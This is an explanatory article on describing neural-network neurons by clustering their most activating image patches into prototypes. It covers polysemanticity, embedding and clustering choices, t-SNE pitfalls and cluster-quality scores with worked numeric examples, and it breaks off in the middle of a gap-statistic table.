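# Describing Neurons by Clustering Their Most Activating Patches into Prototypes

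## What neurons, patches and prototypes are

Clustering a neuron's most activating patches is a way to find out what that neuron, one unit of a trained neural network, responds to. Researchers run a large collection of images through the network, cut out the pieces, or patches, where the neuron's output was highest, and group similar patches together. A typical member of each group, called a prototype, represents one thing the neuron detects. A neuron gets one prototype if its top patches all show dog faces, and two if they show dog faces and teapots. The method belongs to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Most of the work concerns networks that classify photographs, but the method can also be applied to text.

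### A neuron and its activation map

A neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes the outputs of neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinearity. In InceptionV1, an early image classifier from Google that interpretability researchers have studied more closely than almost any other, the nonlinearity is the ReLU, as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe. The ReLU turns every negative number into zero and leaves the rest alone:

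activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the outputs of earlier neurons, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Suppose a car neuron has a weight of 0.5 on a wheel detector, 0.8 on a window detector and −0.6 on a fur detector, and b is 0. If an image of a car produces outputs of 4 from the wheel detector, 5 from the window detector and 0 from the fur detector, the neuron's activation is 0.5 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6. If an image of a dog produces 5 from the fur detector and 0 from the other two, the sum is −3, which the ReLU turns into 0.

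Most of this research deals with convolutional networks, in which a neuron takes its input from a small window, say five positions by five, and the network applies the same weights at every place in the image. One neuron therefore produces a grid of numbers, one activation for each place, called its activation map. Engineers call such a neuron a channel or a unit.

The grid is coarser than the image. The bird classifier in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) shrinks a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7, so one step in the grid is a step of 32 pixels in the photograph. Stretching the grid back to the size of the photograph and overlaying it as a heat map shows roughly where the high values fall.

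Each position in the grid also depends on only a limited region of the image, its receptive field. This region grows with depth, because a window in a later layer covers several positions that each have their own window in the layer before. *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) gives the sizes for VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers, as 7, 27, 75, 107 and 139 pixels on a side, from the first layer to the fifth. A first-layer region is therefore large enough to contain an edge or a spot of colour, and a fifth-layer region can contain a whole face. A patch is the receptive field cut out of the image, which is the piece of input that produced one activation. In a language model, the positions are words or parts of words, and a patch is a snippet of text.

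### Why look at what activates a neuron most

Looking at the inputs that activate a neuron is a quicker way to learn what it does than reading its weights. A neuron with a 5-by-5 window over 256 channels has 6,400 weights, and each applies to the output of another neuron whose role is just as unknown. Neuroscientists studied cells through their inputs long before there were artificial networks to study, showing animals various sights and recording which ones made a cell fire. By 1962 they had found cells in the frog's retina that respond to small moving spots, and cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges.

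The experiment is easy to run on an artificial neuron, since a computer can measure its activation on every image in a collection (the probing dataset) and rank the results. The highest-ranked patches are the neuron's top-activating set. They are used instead of a random sample because a typical patch leaves many neurons at or near zero and so gives little hint of what would excite them. Olah and colleagues found that lower-ranked images were also informative for curve detectors, neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines. The images that activated these neurons most strongly showed clean curves at the expected angle, while those with middling activations showed ragged curves or curves somewhat off the angle.

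Feature visualization, a rival technique, adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to raise the neuron's activation as high as it can. Everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation. A real patch may also contain things that did not, such as the grass in a photograph of a dog. But as Olah and colleagues point out, real patches show how the neuron behaves on ordinary images, including whether it also responds to a second kind of thing.

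### What an average hides

A hundred patches are a lot to look at, and a layer may hold 512 neurons. Rafegas and colleagues proposed boiling each set down to a single picture, which they called the neuron feature. They take up to 100 crops on which the neuron reaches at least 70% of its maximum activation, lay them on top of one another and average them pixel by pixel, giving the stronger crops more weight:

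neuron feature = (w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₙIₙ) / n

Here I₁ is the first crop, and w₁ is the neuron's activation on that crop divided by its highest activation on any image.

For many neurons in VGG-M, the average shows a recognisable feature, such as an oriented edge in the first layer or a dog face, human face, car or flower in deeper layers. For other neurons, the average is blurry. Rafegas and colleagues attribute the blur to variety among the crops, and they speculate that a neuron with a blurry average may contribute to a code spread over many neurons.

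A blurred average doesn't reveal how a neuron's crops differ. They might all show dogs, some facing left and some right, or they might show dogs and teapots. Averaging can also hide colour preferences. If half of a neuron's crops are pure red and half pure cyan, the average is grey, and a colour score computed from that average, like the one Rafegas and colleagues use, will rate the neuron as barely selective for colour, when it may be strongly selective for two colours. The average suits a neuron with one narrow preference. Anyone who doesn't already know that a neuron is like that has to sort the crops before averaging them.

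### Unrelated things in one neuron

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things and monosemantic if it responds to only one. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is neuron 55 in layer 4e, a later layer of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues said it was not detecting something cats and cars share. Feature visualization produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car bonnets, with nothing in common that they could see.

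AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, describes a way to check whether a neuron that responds to both cats and cars is detecting something they share. If it were detecting sleekness, for example, other sleek things such as snakes and ferrets should activate it too. The site says researchers tried this on such neurons and found that only cats and cars activated them.

This example no longer looks settled. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, including Cammarata as a co-author of *Zoom In*, had misread its standard examples. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the new reading is that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. The same report quotes sceptics, including Chris Potts of Stanford, who considers the essay little more than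 a hunch. The sleekness test applies here too. If the new reading is right, V shapes that belong to neither a cat nor a car should excite the neuron. Sorting the neuron's top patches would probably not show which reading is right, because cat pictures and car pictures would fall into separate groups either way.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. They count a neuron as polysemantic only if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and changing those activations alters the model's behaviour in ways connected with both concepts. Top-activating patches provide evidence only about the first condition.

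The best-known explanation for why training produces polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. It can do so if each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, rather than to a single neuron. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. The slight overlaps do little harm as long as the features seldom occur together. Olah and colleagues coined the term for a circuit in InceptionV1 where one layer has a clean car detector and the next appears to spread the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there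 are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Cammarata rejects superposition for the original car circuit, arguing that no later neuron recovers the car signal from the mixture.

If superposition is right, single neurons are hard to describe, and many researchers switched from them to sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks trained to represent a layer's activity as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Neurons have recently regained some support. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in language models are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features. Researchers still disagree about how many neurons are polysemantic.

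### Several varieties of one thing

Two groups of patches do not make a neuron polysemantic. A bell-pepper detector has to respond to red peppers and green ones, whole and sliced; a grocery-store detector has to respond to rows of produce and to a shopfront seen from the car park. Both examples come from Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, whose method draws a separate synthetic picture for each variety. Such varieties are facets: different looks of one concept. (Usage wavers. The glossary of *Zoom In* applies "multifaceted" to any neuron that responds to several cases, the cat-and-car neuron included.)

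Different facets of a neuron can come from separate circuits in the network. Olah and colleagues traced a dog-head detector in InceptionV1 back through earlier layers and found two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other until a later neuron responds to both orientations. The network therefore processes left-facing and right-facing heads separately, even though they belong to one concept.

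The class labels of a neuron's top-activating images don't reliably show whether it responds to facets of one concept or to unrelated concepts. InceptionV1 and VGG-M both learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, about a hundred of which are kinds of dog. A neuron that responds only to dog faces can therefore have dozens of labels in its top-activating set. The distinction itself isn't always clear, either. Nguyen and colleagues describe a neuron whose top images show turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. They suggest "something underwater" as its concept but allow that it may combine unrelated concepts, and two further visualization methods didn't settle the question. Whether the neuron counts as polysemantic depends on how broad a concept one accepts.

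### Embeddings, clusters and prototypes

A neuron's activation isn't enough to tell its patches apart, because a cat face and a car bonnet may both score 9. Researchers therefore give each patch an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar patches get nearby lists. One possible embedding is the column of activations from every channel in the layer at a single position in the grid. In the third convolutional layer of the network that Nguyen and colleagues used, this column has 384 numbers. Cat faces and car bonnets excite different sets of channels, so their columns differ even when the neuron under study has the same activation for both.

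If each embedding is treated as a point in space, similar patches lie close together. A cluster is a set of patches whose points are closer to one another than to the rest. Its prototype represents the cluster and may be the average of its embeddings, the few patches nearest the middle, or a name such as "cat face". If the clustering has gone well, the patches in a cluster already resemble one another, so averaging them is harmless, unlike the averaging used for the neuron feature.

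A prototype shows what makes a neuron fire, not what the neuron then contributes to the network's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows that the two can differ widely. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the output towards the word "John" in text about two unrelated subjects: the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the last of the four Gospels. An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron does not mention John.

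In *activation patching*, a researcher runs a network on two inputs, copies an internal activation from one run into the other, and observes how the output changes. "Patching" here refers to copying the activation, not to patches of images.

"Prototype" has a different meaning in ProtoPNet, the bird classifier of Chen and colleagues, which learns its prototypes during training, ten for each of 200 species. Training pulls patches of each species towards that species' prototypes, then replaces each prototype with the embedding of the nearest real training patch. The finished network classifies a new photograph by how closely parts of it match the prototypes. Clustering a neuron's patches, by contrast, starts from a trained network and does not change it. Chen and colleagues object that explanations fitted after training do not show how a network reaches its decisions. The objection is fair,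 because ProtoPNet computes with its prototypes, whereas an ordinary network does not use the ones a researcher later finds in it. The researcher therefore has to show that those prototypes match what the neuron does.

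## How prototypes are found, step by step

Researchers have no standard program for finding a neuron's prototypes, but most of their methods follow some version of these steps:

1. Run every image in the probing dataset through the network and record the neuron's activations.
2. Rank the images, or the positions within them, and keep the top ones.
3. Limit how many places one image can take in the ranking.
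4. Crop each image to the region that matters to the neuron.
5. Turn each crop into an embedding.
6. Cluster the embeddings.
7. Discard outliers.
8. Choose something to represent each cluster.

Some methods skip a step. Most steps leave the researcher a choice, and a different choice can produce different prototypes for the same neuron.

### Ranking images or positions

A neuron in a convolutional network produces a grid of activations for each image, so the researcher has to decide what to rank. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) ranks every position in every image separately. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) averages each image's grid into one number and ranks the images by that number.

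The two rankings can order images differently. Suppose the grid has 49 positions. An image with an activation of 49 at one position and 0 everywhere else has an average of 1, while an image with an activation of 2 everywhere has an average of 2. The first image ranks far higher by position but lower by average. Averaging therefore favours things that fill the picture, such as grass or water, over small things such as an eye.

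The next choice is how many images or patches to keep. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, keep 20 images per neuron, Gupta and Kumar 50 patches, O'Mahony and colleagues 100 images, and Nguyen and colleagues 1,000. A short list can miss something that activates the neuron slightly less than whatever activates it most, while a long list includes patches that activate it only weakly. Nguyen and colleagues also tried six smaller sets, of 25 to 150 images, but the pictures they made from them were no better.

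*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses by far the largest set, with 400,000 patches per neuron in its main experiment. The method splits a neuron into several new ones, one for each cluster. The experiment uses a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small squares, called tokens, and produces an activation for each. Two random tokens are recorded from each of about 1.3 million images, so the 400,000 patches are roughly 15% of those recorded. A "top-activating set" this large includes many fairly ordinary responses.

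When positions are ranked, a single photograph can fill much of the list with near copies, because neighbouring positions receive almost the same pixels. The copies then form a tight cluster that reflects one photograph and little about the neuron. O'Mahony and colleagues avoid this by averaging, which gives each image one entry. Keeping only the strongest position in each image also works, but if an image shows a cat sitting on a car, only one of them gets onto the list. Bağcı and colleagues allow several tokens from one image because different regions may show different things. They limit the repeats to two by sampling at random, but the sample will often miss the position where the neuron responded most strongly. Gupta and Kumar describe no limit on repeats.

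### Cropping

One way to crop is to cut out the receptive field, the region of the image that can affect the activation. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for its width:

receptive field = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)s₁ + (k₃ − 1)s₁s₂ + …

Here k₁ is the width of the window in the first layer, and s₁ is its stride, the number of positions the window moves at each step. For three layers with windows of 7, 3 and 3 and strides of 2, 2 and 1, the receptive field is 1 + 6 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels. The field grows quickly with depth because the strides multiply.

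In deep layers, the receptive field can be larger than the image. For the last layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, Araujo and colleagues calculate a receptive field of 483 pixels. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) gives 427 for the version in the software library torchvision, whose layers differ in detail. Gupta and Kumar use ResNet-50 on images 224 pixels wide, and their rule is to crop to the receptive field. Taken literally, the rule returns practically the whole image for any neuron at the end of the network's last stage. They also study the end of the previous stage, where the formula gives 267 pixels for torchvision's version, so a crop centred near the middle of the image again contains everything. If a neuron activates strongly at two places in one photograph, both crops show the same picture, and a reader can't tell from it whether the neuron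 responded to, for example, a dog or the sofa it is lying on.

The formula also leaves out how much each pixel in the field influences the neuron. Pixels near the centre have more influence because they have more paths through the network to the neuron. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that this influence falls away from the centre in a bell curve. For ResNet-50, *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* puts the spread of the curve at about 60 pixels in each direction, far less than the theoretical 427.

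The other way to crop is to follow the activation map. Ji and colleagues cut each image down to the region where the map is highest. If the map peaks over the head of a dog on a sofa, the crop shows the head and leaves out the sofa. But the map is coarse, so the researcher has to decide how far around the peak to cut. A tight crop can remove part of what activated the neuron, because the activation at the peak depends on a wider area of the image. For example, if a neuron responds to boats on water but not to boats on trailers, a crop around the hull won't show the difference.

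The choice affects the clusters, because whole photographs tend to group by scene and tight crops by object or texture. Information about size can also be lost, because an outside encoder usually needs input of a fixed size. Gupta and Kumar resize every crop to fit, so a small eye and a large one may end up looking the same.

### Embedding

The embedding determines which patches count as similar. Many researchers use the network's own activations. Nguyen and colleagues use the activations of all channels at one position, while O'Mahony and colleagues average each channel over the whole image, which gives 2,048 numbers in the layer they study. Gupta and Kumar instead use an outside encoder, OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions. The version they use turns each patch into 512 numbers.

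The argument for using the network's own layer is that its activations show which differences the network represents. If two patches produce nearly the same activations there, later layers receive almost no information that distinguishes them. Bağcı and colleagues give a similar reason for comparing images within the original network when they score their results. They wanted to count only concepts that the network already encodes.

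CLIP may impose distinctions that the network lacks. For example, a network that learned only to tell animals from vehicles might barely distinguish huskies from foxes. Captions mention both, so CLIP will probably place them apart, and a neuron that detects pointed ears will seem to have two prototypes. CLIP may also miss differences that captions rarely mention, such as the exact angle of a curve, which can be all that a neuron in an early layer responds to.

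The network's own layer has a weakness too, because its embedding includes every other neuron's response to the patch. For example, a neuron that detects round shapes may respond to both apples and clocks. Other neurons in the layer respond to stems or clock hands, which moves the two sets of patches apart in the embedding, even though the neuron under study responds to the same feature in both. The risk is greatest near the end of a classifier, where training has pushed the layers to separate the classes. Bağcı and colleagues reduce it by clustering contribution vectors, which list how much each neuron of the previous layer added to the activation.

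Clusters tend to score better when they are checked with the same embedding that produced them. Bağcı and colleagues scored their new neurons by how similar each neuron's top 100 images were to one another in the layer's own activations. Neurons built from clusters of those same activations scored 80 out of 100, and neurons built from contribution vectors scored 65. However, when three vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, compared the top images directly, the results favored the neurons built from contribution vectors.

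The researcher also has to choose a measure of distance. O'Mahony and colleagues use Euclidean distance, the length of a straight line between two points, because earlier work found that it predicts how similar two images look to people. Gupta and Kumar use cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two embeddings. The embeddings (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 apart in Euclidean distance, but their cosine distance is 0 because the second is twice the first. Cosine distance therefore compares the pattern of a response and ignores its overall strength.

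### Three ways to cluster

A small example shows how the common clustering methods differ. Suppose seven patches have the one-dimensional embeddings 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 24. By eye, they form two groups, 1 to 3 and 10 to 12, and 24 is an outlier.

*K-means* requires the researcher to choose the number of clusters, k. It places k centres, often at random, and assigns each patch to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its patches and reassigns the patches, repeating both steps until the assignments stop changing. With k = 2 and centres starting at 2 and 11, the clusters are {1, 2, 3} and {10, 11, 12, 24}. The stray patch at 24 pulls the second centre to 14.25, beyond the three patches that belong together at 10, 11 and 12.

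If the centres start at 1 and 24 instead, k-means puts the first six patches into one cluster and leaves 24 by itself. A common way to choose between runs is to add up the squared distances from each patch to its centre and keep the run with the lowest total. Here that rule gives the worse answer, because the total is 125.5 when the two real groups are merged and 130.75 when they are separate.

K-means also divides neighbouring clusters with a straight boundary halfway between their centres. Gupta and Kumar list this as a limit of their method, since k-means assumes compact, rounded clusters. Photographs of a head turning gradually from left to right might form a long curved strip, which k-means would cut into pieces.

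*Agglomerative clustering* starts with each patch in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The researcher sets a threshold distance at which merging stops, which determines the number of clusters. If we measure the distance between two clusters as the distance between their averages, the example soon reaches three clusters, with averages of 2, 11 and 24. A threshold of 5 stops the merging there. A threshold of 10 allows one more merge, because 2 and 11 are 9 apart, and this again joins the two real groups. O'Mahony and colleagues use a variant called Ward linkage, which at each step chooses the merge that least increases the spread within clusters.

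*HDBSCAN* looks for dense regions. In effect, it links every two patches that lie within a certain distance of each other, then shrinks that distance. At a distance of 13, the links connect all seven patches. Below 12, the patch at 24 loses its only link. The researcher has set a minimum cluster size, say three, so HDBSCAN treats this lone patch as an outlier. Below 7, the other six patches split into two groups of three, both large enough to count as clusters. The full algorithm also stretches the distances around isolated patches, so that a few strays are less likely to connect two groups. Each patch in a cluster gets a membership probability between 0 and 1. Because HDBSCAN groups patches by density rather than by distance from a centre, it can keep a curved strip of patches in one cluster.

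HDBSCAN does not need the number of clusters in advance, but the minimum cluster size strongly influences how many it finds. Bağcı and colleagues normally set this minimum to 1,000 patches, which is possible only with very large top-activating sets. In some experiments they lowered it to get more clusters per neuron, so that their method would produce about as many new neurons as the methods they compared it with.

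Replacing HDBSCAN with k-means lowered the similarity score of the new neurons from 65 to 53, and the vision-language models preferred the HDBSCAN version. Another test measured how well a single named concept predicts a neuron's activation across many images, and k-means scored slightly higher there, at 36 to 34. K-means was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had to find eight clusters in every neuron, including neurons that HDBSCAN would not have split.

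### Outliers and representatives

K-means and agglomerative clustering assign every patch to a cluster, even when it fits badly. Researchers can then remove the patches farthest from their cluster's centre and drop clusters with very few members. HDBSCAN does this during clustering. Either way, the remaining clusters are cleaner, but the prototypes describe only part of what activated the neuron, so the share of patches discarded is worth reporting alongside them.

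The last step is to choose what represents each cluster. An average embedding can be compared with any new patch, but it can't be viewed as an image. Bağcı and colleagues give patches with a high membership probability more weight in the average, which reduces the influence of uncertain members. If the average is in CLIP's space, CLIP can also compare it with words, which is a first step towards naming the cluster. Alternatively, the patches nearest the average can represent the cluster. They are easy to inspect and typical of the cluster, but they aren't necessarily the ones that activate the neuron most, and they also include incidental details such as the background.

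### Clusters as starting points for synthetic images

Nguyen and colleagues wanted clusters for a particular purpose, which was to improve feature visualization. When that technique starts from random noise, it tends to mix a neuron's facets, for example by putting the colours of red and green peppers into one picture. They reasoned that starting near a single facet would keep the facets apart. For a neuron inside the network, their algorithm runs as follows:

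1. Rank the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, or patches of them if the neuron has a small receptive field, and take the top 1,000.
2. Record the activations of the neuron's own layer for each one.
3. Reduce each list of activations to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most.
4. Reduce the 50 numbers to two with t-SNE, a method for drawing maps of complicated data.
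5. Run k-means on the map, with k set by hand.
6. In each cluster, take the 15 images nearest the centre and average them pixel by pixel.
7. Start feature visualization from that average.

Each neuron in the final layer stands for one class. For these neurons, the method replaces the top 1,000 with the roughly 1,300 training images of that class, takes the embeddings from the layer before, and sets k to 10. Averaging 15 images worked better than using 1, 50, 100 or 200. The average is blurry, but it only has to supply a rough layout of colours because the later adjustments fill in the detail.

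The synthetic picture may not resemble the images in its cluster. The procedure produced what looked like a whole pepper when it started from stuffed or cut-open ones. In one of the deep layers, a white photocopier and a truck both turned into a yellow dog. The synthetic pictures may therefore misrepresent the clusters, so the real images near each centre are a safer guide.

Setting k by hand also doesn't show how many facets a neuron has. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a higher k might have separated the images of turtles, divers, whales and sharks that activate their underwater neuron. They warn that the largest cluster may be large because it is shapeless and k-means failed to divide it, rather than because it holds the most typical images.

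### The risk of clustering a map

The weakest step in this algorithm is running k-means on a t-SNE map. T-SNE arranges points on a flat map so that near neighbours in the original data stay together. It doesn't keep larger distances in proportion, so gaps on the map may not match gaps in the data.

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that t-SNE can recover clusters that are well separated in the data. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, presented real datasets in which t-SNE fails to show strong clusters, and changing the settings did not fix this. They also found that real data often violate the assumptions behind the 2017 proof.

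A t-SNE map can also show false clusters. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that any map with clear clusters could have come from data whose clusters are arbitrarily weak. In one example, the map shows two distinct clusters although all the points in the data are almost equally far apart. In another, a third of the data points are outliers, but the map puts them into two neat clusters. A slight change in the distances between points can also produce a very different map.

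These results are compatible, because Linderman and Steinerberger's guarantee applies to data that are already well separated. The researcher is still trying to learn whether a neuron's patches are well separated, so the presence or absence of islands on the map is weak evidence of whether the neuron has several prototypes or one. Running k-means on the map makes this worse, because it returns k clusters whatever the map looks like.

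A false cluster does little harm for Nguyen and colleagues' purpose, because it only adds a starting image that may lead to a picture much like another one. It matters much more to someone counting the different things a neuron responds to. For that, it is better to cluster the original embeddings, or the 50 numbers from PCA, and draw a map only to display the result. O'Mahony and colleagues cluster first, then draw the map with a similar method called UMAP.

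Reducing the embeddings' dimensions before clustering may still have some benefit. When Bağcı and colleagues applied UMAP before HDBSCAN, the similarity score of their new neurons fell from 63 to 54, but the score on the test with a single named concept rose from 29 to 39.

### Neuron 35 from start to finish

O'Mahony and colleagues designed their method to split polysemantic neurons into separate concepts. They applied it to Inception V3, using 130 randomly chosen images from each ImageNet class. One of their examples is neuron 35, in a layer of 2,048 channels near the end of the network.

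The method first averages each channel over each image, which gives each image an embedding of 2,048 numbers, and then takes the 100 images with the highest average for neuron 35. These include many pictures of apples and many of sports. A net-like pattern dominates three others.

Next, they run agglomerative clustering on the 100 embeddings and stop merging at a distance of 15. They use this step only to find the number of clusters, which for neuron 35 is three. Raising the threshold slightly, to about 16, would have given two clusters, as would any threshold from there up to about 28.

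They then run k-means on the same embeddings with k = 3. This second round of clustering gives each cluster a centre, which makes it easy to find and remove the images that fit badly. They also drop any cluster with fewer than five images. This removes the net-like group, which has only three, and leaves the apples and the sports.

Finally, they average the embeddings that remain in each cluster and scale the result to a length of 1:

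concept vector = average embedding / length of the average embedding

Neuron 35 now has two concept vectors, which serve as its prototypes. Multiplying each number in a vector by the corresponding number in an image's embedding and adding up the products gives a score for how strongly the image matches that vector. The best matches are apples for one vector and sports scenes for the other. Feature visualization gives a similar result. The apple vector produces round shapes with a hollow for the stem, and the sports vector produces large green areas like playing fields. For neuron 35 itself, the technique produces nothing recognisable.

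The same settings do not split every neuron. Neuron 16 responds to many kinds of elliptical objects, and its images stay in one cluster, so the other neurons in the layer do not always separate different objects. Neuron 1's images split into scuba divers and general underwater scenes such as coral, which are closer to facets of one concept than to unrelated concepts. A higher threshold merges these two clusters.

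The two prototypes of neuron 35 are based on only 52 of its 100 most activating images, because the clean-up removed the other 48. The apple and sports clusters are far apart in the final measurements, partly because the clean-up removed images that fitted neither. Whether the net-like group becomes a prototype depends on the size of the top-activating set. In a set of 1,000 images with the same proportion of nets, the group would have had about 30 members and might well have become a third prototype.

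O'Mahony and colleagues also report that the images match their concept vector much better than they match the neuron's own direction, the vector with a 1 for neuron 35 and a 0 for every other neuron. This comparison is not very informative, because it uses cosine similarity. An average of embeddings nearly always points in roughly the same direction as the embeddings that went into it, while the neuron's direction reflects only one of the 2,048 numbers. The average embedding of randomly chosen photographs would probably also match the images better than the neuron's direction does.

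The concept vectors also contain much that has nothing to do with neuron 35. The apple vector describes how the whole layer responds to pictures of apples, so averaging the layer's activations over a folder of apple photographs would give a similar vector without looking at neuron 35. The clusters show which kinds of image excite the neuron, but not what about an apple excites it.

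## How many clusters there are and how good they are

Nguyen and colleagues listed the true number of facets as an open question in their 2016 paper. Two neurons that respond to underwater pictures show why it is hard to answer.

Nguyen and colleagues' example neuron, which is activated by turtles, divers, whales and sharks, may respond to four separate things or to one broad thing. Increasing k would not show which, because turtles and sharks look different and k-means could separate them either way.

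For Neuron 1, O'Mahony and colleagues get separate clusters for scuba divers and general underwater scenes if they stop merging at a threshold from about 14 to 17, and a single cluster above 17. They used 15, but 15 is no more correct than 18. They suggest that concepts may vary continuously rather than form separate units. If so, a neuron like this has no true number of clusters.

### Whether a correct number exists

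A fixed k can split patches too finely. Nguyen and colleagues' ten clusters for bell peppers include separate ones for green peppers on the plant, on a cutting board and against a dark background. Their ten clusters for fishing reels include separate ones for reels on white, dark, blue and green backgrounds. Few people would say the neuron detects something different on each background.

Photographs often have structure at several levels. Suppose eight patches have the one-dimensional embeddings 0, 1, 4, 5, 20, 21, 24 and 25. The first four show dogs, two facing left and two facing right. The last four show teapots, two from the side and two from above. Whether two or four clusters is the right number depends on the researcher's question. A researcher needs the two large clusters to learn whether the neuron is polysemantic, and the four small ones to trace how the network handles left-facing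 and right-facing heads.

Some counts are still less arbitrary than others, and one sign of this is that the count stays the same over a wide range of thresholds. If we measure the distance between clusters as the distance between their averages, the eight patches form four clusters for thresholds between 1 and 4, and two clusters for thresholds between 4 and 20, so the split into dogs and teapots holds over a much wider range. O'Mahony and colleagues' neurons also differ in this respect. Neuron 35, which responds to apples and sports, has two clusters for thresholds from about 16 to 28, while neuron 1 has two only from about 14 to 17.

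The thresholds themselves do not carry over to other experiments. O'Mahony and colleagues use Ward linkage, which in its usual form measures the distance between two clusters as

Ward distance = √(2mn / (m + n)) × distance between the averages

where m and n are the numbers of images in the two clusters. For two clusters of 50 images, the multiplier is about 7. For two clusters of 200, it is about 14. If neuron 1 had 400 top images with the same two groups in the same proportions, those groups would merge at about 34 instead of 17. A threshold of 15 would then probably split them further, although nothing about the neuron had changed.

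Clusters are always counted at some level of detail. For a neuron like number 35, many levels give the same count, so it is reasonable to call that count the neuron's number of prototypes. For a neuron like number 1, reporting both counts and the thresholds at which they change is more informative.

### The silhouette score

The silhouette score, which the statistician Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987, is a common way to grade a clustering. It uses two distances for each patch:

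- a is the average distance from the patch to the others in its own cluster.
- b is the average distance from the patch to the members of the nearest other cluster.

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

The result is close to 1 if the patch is much nearer to its own cluster than to any other. It is 0 if the patch is equally near to its own cluster and the next nearest one, and negative if it is nearer to another cluster than to its own. The score of the whole clustering is the average over all patches.

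Suppose six patches lie at 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, and we put them into two clusters of three. For the patch at 0, a is (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5 and b is (8 + 9 + 10) / 3 = 9, so its silhouette is (9 - 1.5) / 9 = 0.83. The patches at 1 and 2 get 0.88 and 0.79. By symmetry, the other three patches get the same values, so the average is 0.83.

Splitting off the patch at 8 as a third cluster lowers the score to 0.49. The patch at 8 gets 0 by convention because it is alone in its cluster, and the patch at 9 gets 0 because it is as close to 8 as to 10. Two clusters therefore score higher than three, as they should.

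Now suppose the patches lie at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. These evenly spaced patches form no clusters, but splitting them in half still gives a score of 0.51. Splitting them into three pairs gives 0.42, so a researcher who tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the one with the best score will report two. A positive score therefore doesn't prove that two clusters exist. The researcher also can't check whether a single cluster would score higher, because with only one cluster there is no other cluster to compare it with, so b is undefined.

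The score also favours the coarser clustering when patches have structure at two levels. The eight pictures of dogs and teapots score 0.85 when split into two clusters and 0.75 when split into four, even though the four smaller groups are just as real.

No fixed threshold can solve these problems, because the score for data without clusters depends on the distance measure and the number of dimensions. The row of points from 0 to 5 scores 0.51 with ordinary distances but 0.74 with squared ones. For embeddings of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so it tends to give higher silhouettes than Euclidean distance for the same patches. Extra dimensions lower the score. If embeddings vary independently in hundreds of dimensions, they are all almost equally far apart, and cutting them in half gives a score near 0. Embeddings of photographs fall somewhere in between,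 because many of their dimensions are correlated.

Discarding outliers also raises the score, even if the data have no clusters. For example, ten patches evenly spaced on a line at 0 to 9 score 0.56 when we split them into two groups of five. If we then drop the two patches farthest from the centre of each group, only 1, 2, 3 and 6, 7, 8 remain. The removal leaves a gap between the groups, which raises the score to about 0.73. Researchers who remove outliers should also report the score from before the removal.

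### Methods that can return a single cluster

The *gap statistic* compares the patches with reference data that have no clusters. For each number of clusters k, the researcher runs k-means on the patches and adds up the squared distances from each patch to its cluster's centre. This total, W, always falls as k grows, so a low W means little by itself. The researcher therefore repeats the procedure on many random reference sets that cover the same range as the patches:

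gap(k) = average of log W in the reference sets − log W in the patches

A large gap means that k clusters fit the patches much better than they fit data without clusters. The usual rule is to choose the smallest k whose gap is at least as large as the gap for k + 1 minus a small allowance for randomness in the reference sets.

The table shows the calculation for the patches at 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10. For brevity, it uses one evenly spaced reference set (0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10) instead of many random ones.

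| Clusters | W in the patches | W in the reference set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 | −0.36 |
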